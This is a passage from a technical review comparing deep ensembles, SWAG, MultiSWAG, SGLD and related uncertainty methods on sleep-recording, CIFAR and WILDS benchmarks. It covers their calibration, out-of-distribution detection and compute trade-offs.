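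As a percentage of the single network's loss, however, not every method's gain grew under shift. SWAG reduced U-Sleep's NLL by 26% on familiar data and 22% on shifted data, and CNN-GRU's by 15% on both. The ensemble's reduction rose from 24% to 38% for U-Sleep and from 12% to 18% for CNN-GRU, while MultiSWAG's rose from 28% to 35% and from 16% to 17%. These increases fit the idea that networks from different basins disagree most about unfamiliar inputs, although MultiSWA's reduction fell from 17% to 10% for CNN-GRU.

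Some of U-Sleep's large gain may come from unstable training. Over five runs, the 95% interval for its single-network score on shifted data was ±0.149, almost as large as the gap between the single network and the ensemble. An ensemble of ten protects against an unlucky run, which is useful but is not the same as representing uncertainty. CNN-GRU was more stable and gained less. Its ECE on shifted data fell only from 7.1% for one network to 6.6% for the ensemble, while U-Sleep's fell from 7.7% to 4.7%.

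SGLD did much better here than in the CIFAR-10 comparison where it collapsed. Strong weight decay is a likely reason. U-Sleep's coefficient was 0.003, so at the chosen learning rate of 0.1, a deviation in a direction the data don't constrain shrinks to about a third in about 3,300 steps, or two epochs. For CNN-GRU this takes six epochs. Both chains ran for 85 epochs, long enough to reach the prior's spread in those directions. In steep directions the minibatch noise must still have been far larger than the added noise, because the step size was the largest of the five the researchers tried.

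The other methods were less consistent. A last-layer Laplace approximation gave the same scores as the single network. A variational method with a fixed variance came close to the ensemble on CNN-GRU (−0.356) but hardly improved U-Sleep (−0.473). Mean-field variational inference made the log predictive density worse on familiar data and better on shifted data for both networks.

### Average ranks and average scores

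Sørensen and colleagues also ranked all 24 combinations of method and network within each group of recordings, then averaged each method's ranks over the six groups and both networks. On log predictive density, MultiSWAG came first with an average rank of 4.4, followed by MultiSWA (6.1), the deep ensemble (6.7), SWAG (8.7) and SGLD (10.2). A single network averaged 18.0. Without the familiar recordings, the averages over the remaining five shifted groups were 4.7 for MultiSWAG, 6.2 for the ensemble, 6.8 for MultiSWA, 9.1 for SWAG and 9.9 for SGLD.

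MultiSWAG ranks ahead of the ensemble, but the ensemble has the better mean score on shifted data for both networks. This can happen if MultiSWAG is slightly better on most groups and clearly worse on one or two, since ranks ignore the size of a difference. The mean score matters more to someone worried about rare bad failures. Neither measure separates the two methods convincingly. The researchers drew their ensembles of ten from a pool of only 20 networks, so the ensembles share members and the published intervals understate how much a fresh ensemble could differ.

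SWAG, which samples weights, beat SWA, which only averages them, on all four main scores on shifted data for both networks, and MultiSWAG beat MultiSWA. For CNN-GRU, SWA improved the macro F1 score by 1.2 points on familiar recordings but by only 0.1 on shifted ones, where its accuracy fell slightly. Averaging weights can therefore improve validation scores without making a network more robust to shift.

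Spindle, an established program of a much older kind, combines a small convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. On shifted data, its labels agreed with the human scorers' as well as the U-Sleep ensemble's did, but its probabilities were poor, with a log predictive density of −0.676.

The researchers limit their conclusions to rodent sleep scoring and five fairly small groups of recordings. Several factors change at once in most groups, so the results cannot show whether the methods work better with a new species than with new equipment.

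### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model average can also flag inputs on which its prediction may be unreliable, usually by the entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. This entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. Sørensen and colleagues used it to pick out recordings from the shifted groups, windows that a scorer had marked as containing an artifact, and windows that two human scorers had labelled differently.

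The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen target has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-target. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last column instead gives the error rate of a system that passes its most uncertain windows to a human expert. This rate covers only the windows the system keeps and is averaged over all possible fractions kept, and lower is better. Each cell lists U-Sleep first and CNN-GRU second.

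| Method | Shifted recordings | Artifacts | Scorer disagreement | Error on windows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.44, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.054, 0.055 |
| SWA | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.49, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.049, 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.82, 0.83 | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.041, 0.052 |
| SGLD | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.041, 0.042 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.027, 0.036 |
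| MultiSWAG | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.56, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.026, 0.048 |

Most methods recognised shifted recordings better than one network did. But SWA achieved most of the improvement even though it is itself a single network, so disagreement between networks explains little of it. Spindle scored 0.88, better than any of the model averages, although its probabilities were poor.

How well each method detected artifacts depended on the network. SGLD was the best method for U-Sleep but no better than a single network for CNN-GRU, where the methods built on weight averaging did well. The single U-Sleep network scored below 0.5, so it was more certain about windows with artifacts than about clean ones. Movement may explain this, since it disturbs the signal but is also good evidence that the animal is awake.

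No method was consistently better at finding windows on which the human scorers disagreed. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the mean entropy of the individual networks plus a remainder that measures how much the networks disagree. If two networks give "REM" the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, with the rest on one other stage, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 0.69 nats. The networks' own entropies average 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 is disagreement. If both networks give 0.5, the entropy is also 0.69 but none of it is disagreement. Human scorers probably disagree when the signal is ambiguous, as in the second case, and one good network can recognise that. In the study, the disagreement term was generally worse than the mean entropy at finding these windows, and the mean entropy was not consistently better than the total.

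The ensemble was the most reliable choice for deciding which windows to pass to an expert. It halved the error on U-Sleep and reduced it by a third on CNN-GRU. CNN-GRU's SWA network was among the best at recognising shifted recordings but the worst in the table at identifying which windows it had got wrong.

A model average may not be necessary if the goal is only to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg consider deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty in general, but they also place several methods that need only one network and one forward pass among the best detectors. These methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features.

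### Sampling around each member of a growing ensemble

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* examined whether sampling around every member is worthwhile as the ensemble grows. For each of five combinations of network and data set, the researchers trained 30 networks and formed random ensembles of up to 20 members. They compared plain ensembles with ensembles of SWA networks, of SWAG fits, and of two kinds of Laplace approximation.

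The table gives the log predictive density on familiar test images for a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on CIFAR-100. The last column gives the average rank among the five methods over all data sets. Each cell lists the values for the plain, SWA and SWAG ensembles, in that order.

| Members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.215, −0.191, −0.146 | −1.022, −1.002, −0.960 | 4.6, 3.5, 1.4 |
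| 2 | −0.161, −0.160, −0.136 | −0.885, −0.876, −0.863 | 4.1, 2.9, 1.7 |
| 5 | −0.134, −0.141, −0.130 | −0.799, −0.796, −0.802 | 2.7, 2.6, 2.4 |
| 10 | −0.125, −0.134, −0.128 | −0.770, −0.768, −0.782 | 2.2, 2.6, 2.9 |
| 20 | −0.120, −0.130, −0.127 | −0.755, −0.754, −0.772 | 2.2, 2.6, 3.1 |

SWAG is the best of the five with one or two members but falls behind plain ensembles at ten. The calibration figures suggest that this is because averaging makes SWAG underconfident. On CIFAR-100, going from one member to twenty raised the SWAG ensemble's accuracy from 74.4% to 79.4%, but also raised its ECE from 0.020 to 0.079. Averaging predictions cannot raise the mean confidence, because the largest entry of an average is at most the average of the largest entries. If each member is already well calibrated, its confidence is about 74%, so the ensemble's confidence is at least five points too low. Plain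 networks start out overconfident, so averaging improves their calibration until the ensemble becomes underconfident. Holodnak and Wollaber found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where in some cases the ECE was lowest with about three members and then rose.

A smaller covariance scale usually helps SWAG ensembles. On CIFAR-10 with five or ten members, the SWAG ensemble outperformed the plain one at an intermediate scale, but its advantage shrank as the ensemble grew. Another option, which the researchers did not try, is to fit a temperature to the ensemble's averaged predictions.

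The experiments on unfamiliar data tested only whether the models could detect it. Classifiers for CIFAR images had to recognise photographs of house numbers or images from the other CIFAR set as foreign, and film-review classifiers had to do the same with financial news. Sampling around each ensemble member improved detection at every ensemble size, but with ten or more members the gain was very small and came with worse predicted probabilities on familiar data. On the molecular task, the SWA ensemble was better than the SWAG ensemble at both detection and predicted probabilities.

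### Reconciling the two studies

Across the studies of ten-member ensembles on familiar data, MultiSWAG beat the plain ensemble on sleep recordings but usually lost to it on the other tasks. The gain on sleep recordings came from moving each member to its weight average, since MultiSWA did as well as MultiSWAG or slightly better. Sampling around the average added nothing there, as on CIFAR.

Switching to the average probably helped more on the sleep data than on CIFAR because the original networks were trained differently. The CIFAR networks finished with a learning rate lowered towards zero. Sørensen and colleagues trained with Adam at a rate of 0.0001 and don't mention lowering it, so their final weights were probably still fluctuating, and averaging removes those fluctuations. The gain is likely to be smaller for anyone who already lowers the learning rate.

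Under shift, sampling improved on MultiSWA for the sleep networks, clearly for CNN-GRU and hardly at all for U-Sleep. Accuracy falls more than confidence on shifted data, so a further reduction in confidence, which hurts a large ensemble on familiar data, can help there. But MultiSWAG still did not beat the plain ensemble's mean score. Both studies therefore suggest that, with ten runs available, averaging across basins provides nearly all the benefit, while sampling within them helps or hurts slightly depending on the data.

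### Realistic shifts in images and text

Seligmann and colleagues ran a broader comparison on WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts from real applications. In the four image tasks, networks estimated the wealth of African regions from satellite photographs, identified animals in pictures from new camera traps, classified land use in later years, and recognised genetic treatments of cells in new experimental batches. The two text tasks involved toxic comments and product reviews. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network for every task except wealth estimation.

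For the three fine-tuned image classifiers, every kind of ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated under shift than every single-basin method. This was true even though all members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their last layers and in the randomness of training. Sampling around the members gave a small further gain. MultiSWAG was among the most accurate methods but was more overconfident than the plain ensemble, even though a single SWAG fit was better calibrated than a single network. This reversal, which the researchers do not explain, is a reason to check the final ensemble's calibration instead of inferring it from one member. On the camera-trap images, a single SWAG fit was about as accurate as a plain ensemble.

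The wealth estimates were too noisy to rank the methods by accuracy, but on that task ensembles of approximate posteriors were generally better calibrated than the plain ensemble.

Ensembles gave no benefit on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they converged to the same basin. That agrees with the results on linear connectivity, but the image classifiers also started from a shared network and gained a lot from ensembling. Training length does not explain the difference either, since the text networks trained for 84,000 steps and the camera-trap networks for 97,000. SWAG was the least confident method on both text tasks, and on the product reviews it was underconfident.

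They warn that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. In the comparison of adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, a deep ensemble did lower the NLL, though on familiar questions. Fine-tuned members may share a loss basin and still make usefully different predictions, or the new adapter weights may let them move far enough apart.

On a data set of tissue images, Seligmann and colleagues also found that batch normalisation caused much of the performance loss under shift. Before doing ten runs, it makes sense to test whether a different normalisation layer removes part of the problem.

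### One, three or ten training runs

SWAG has the best support when there is compute for about one run, provided its collection phase is short. In the sleep study it took a tenth of a run and got 58% of the ensemble's gain on shifted data for U-Sleep and 82% for CNN-GRU. SGLD took two and a half runs and did better than SWAG on one network and worse on the other.

A long collection phase removes SWAG's advantage over an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the 2025 study trained each network for up to 100 epochs and then collected weights for another 100, so one SWAG fit took as much training as two networks. An ensemble of two networks had a better log predictive density, −0.885 against −0.960. On CIFAR-10 with the large network, the collection phase took 25 epochs after up to 200 epochs of training. SWAG scored −0.146 there, better than the −0.161 of an ensemble of two, which takes nearly twice as much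 training. Searching for the learning rate also adds compute.

With three training runs, the best choice is probably to add a short SWAG phase to each, which brings the total to about 3.3 runs. The 2025 study has no ensembles of three, but SWAG ranked first with two members and was still slightly ahead with five. On CIFAR-10, two SWAG fits of the large network (−0.136) nearly matched five plain networks (−0.134) with less than half the training. Evidence under shift is more limited at this ensemble size and comes mainly from Wilson and Izmailov's tests on corrupted images, since Sørensen and colleagues tested only ten-member ensembles on shifted recordings. Three SWAG fits with thirty draws each need 90 forward passes per prediction, so three plain networks with a fitted temperature may be better for a service with many users.

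With ten runs, a plain deep ensemble is the safest choice. It had the best mean log predictive density on shifted sleep recordings for both networks, ranked first on familiar data in the 2025 study, and needs 10 passes per prediction, whereas MultiSWAG as tested needed 300. MultiSWAG had a better average rank on the sleep data, so it is a reasonable option when few predictions are needed and the draws take little compute. Going beyond ten runs helps little. On CIFAR-100, increasing the plain ensemble from ten to twenty members improved the log predictive density by 0.015, compared with 0.137 for going from one to two.
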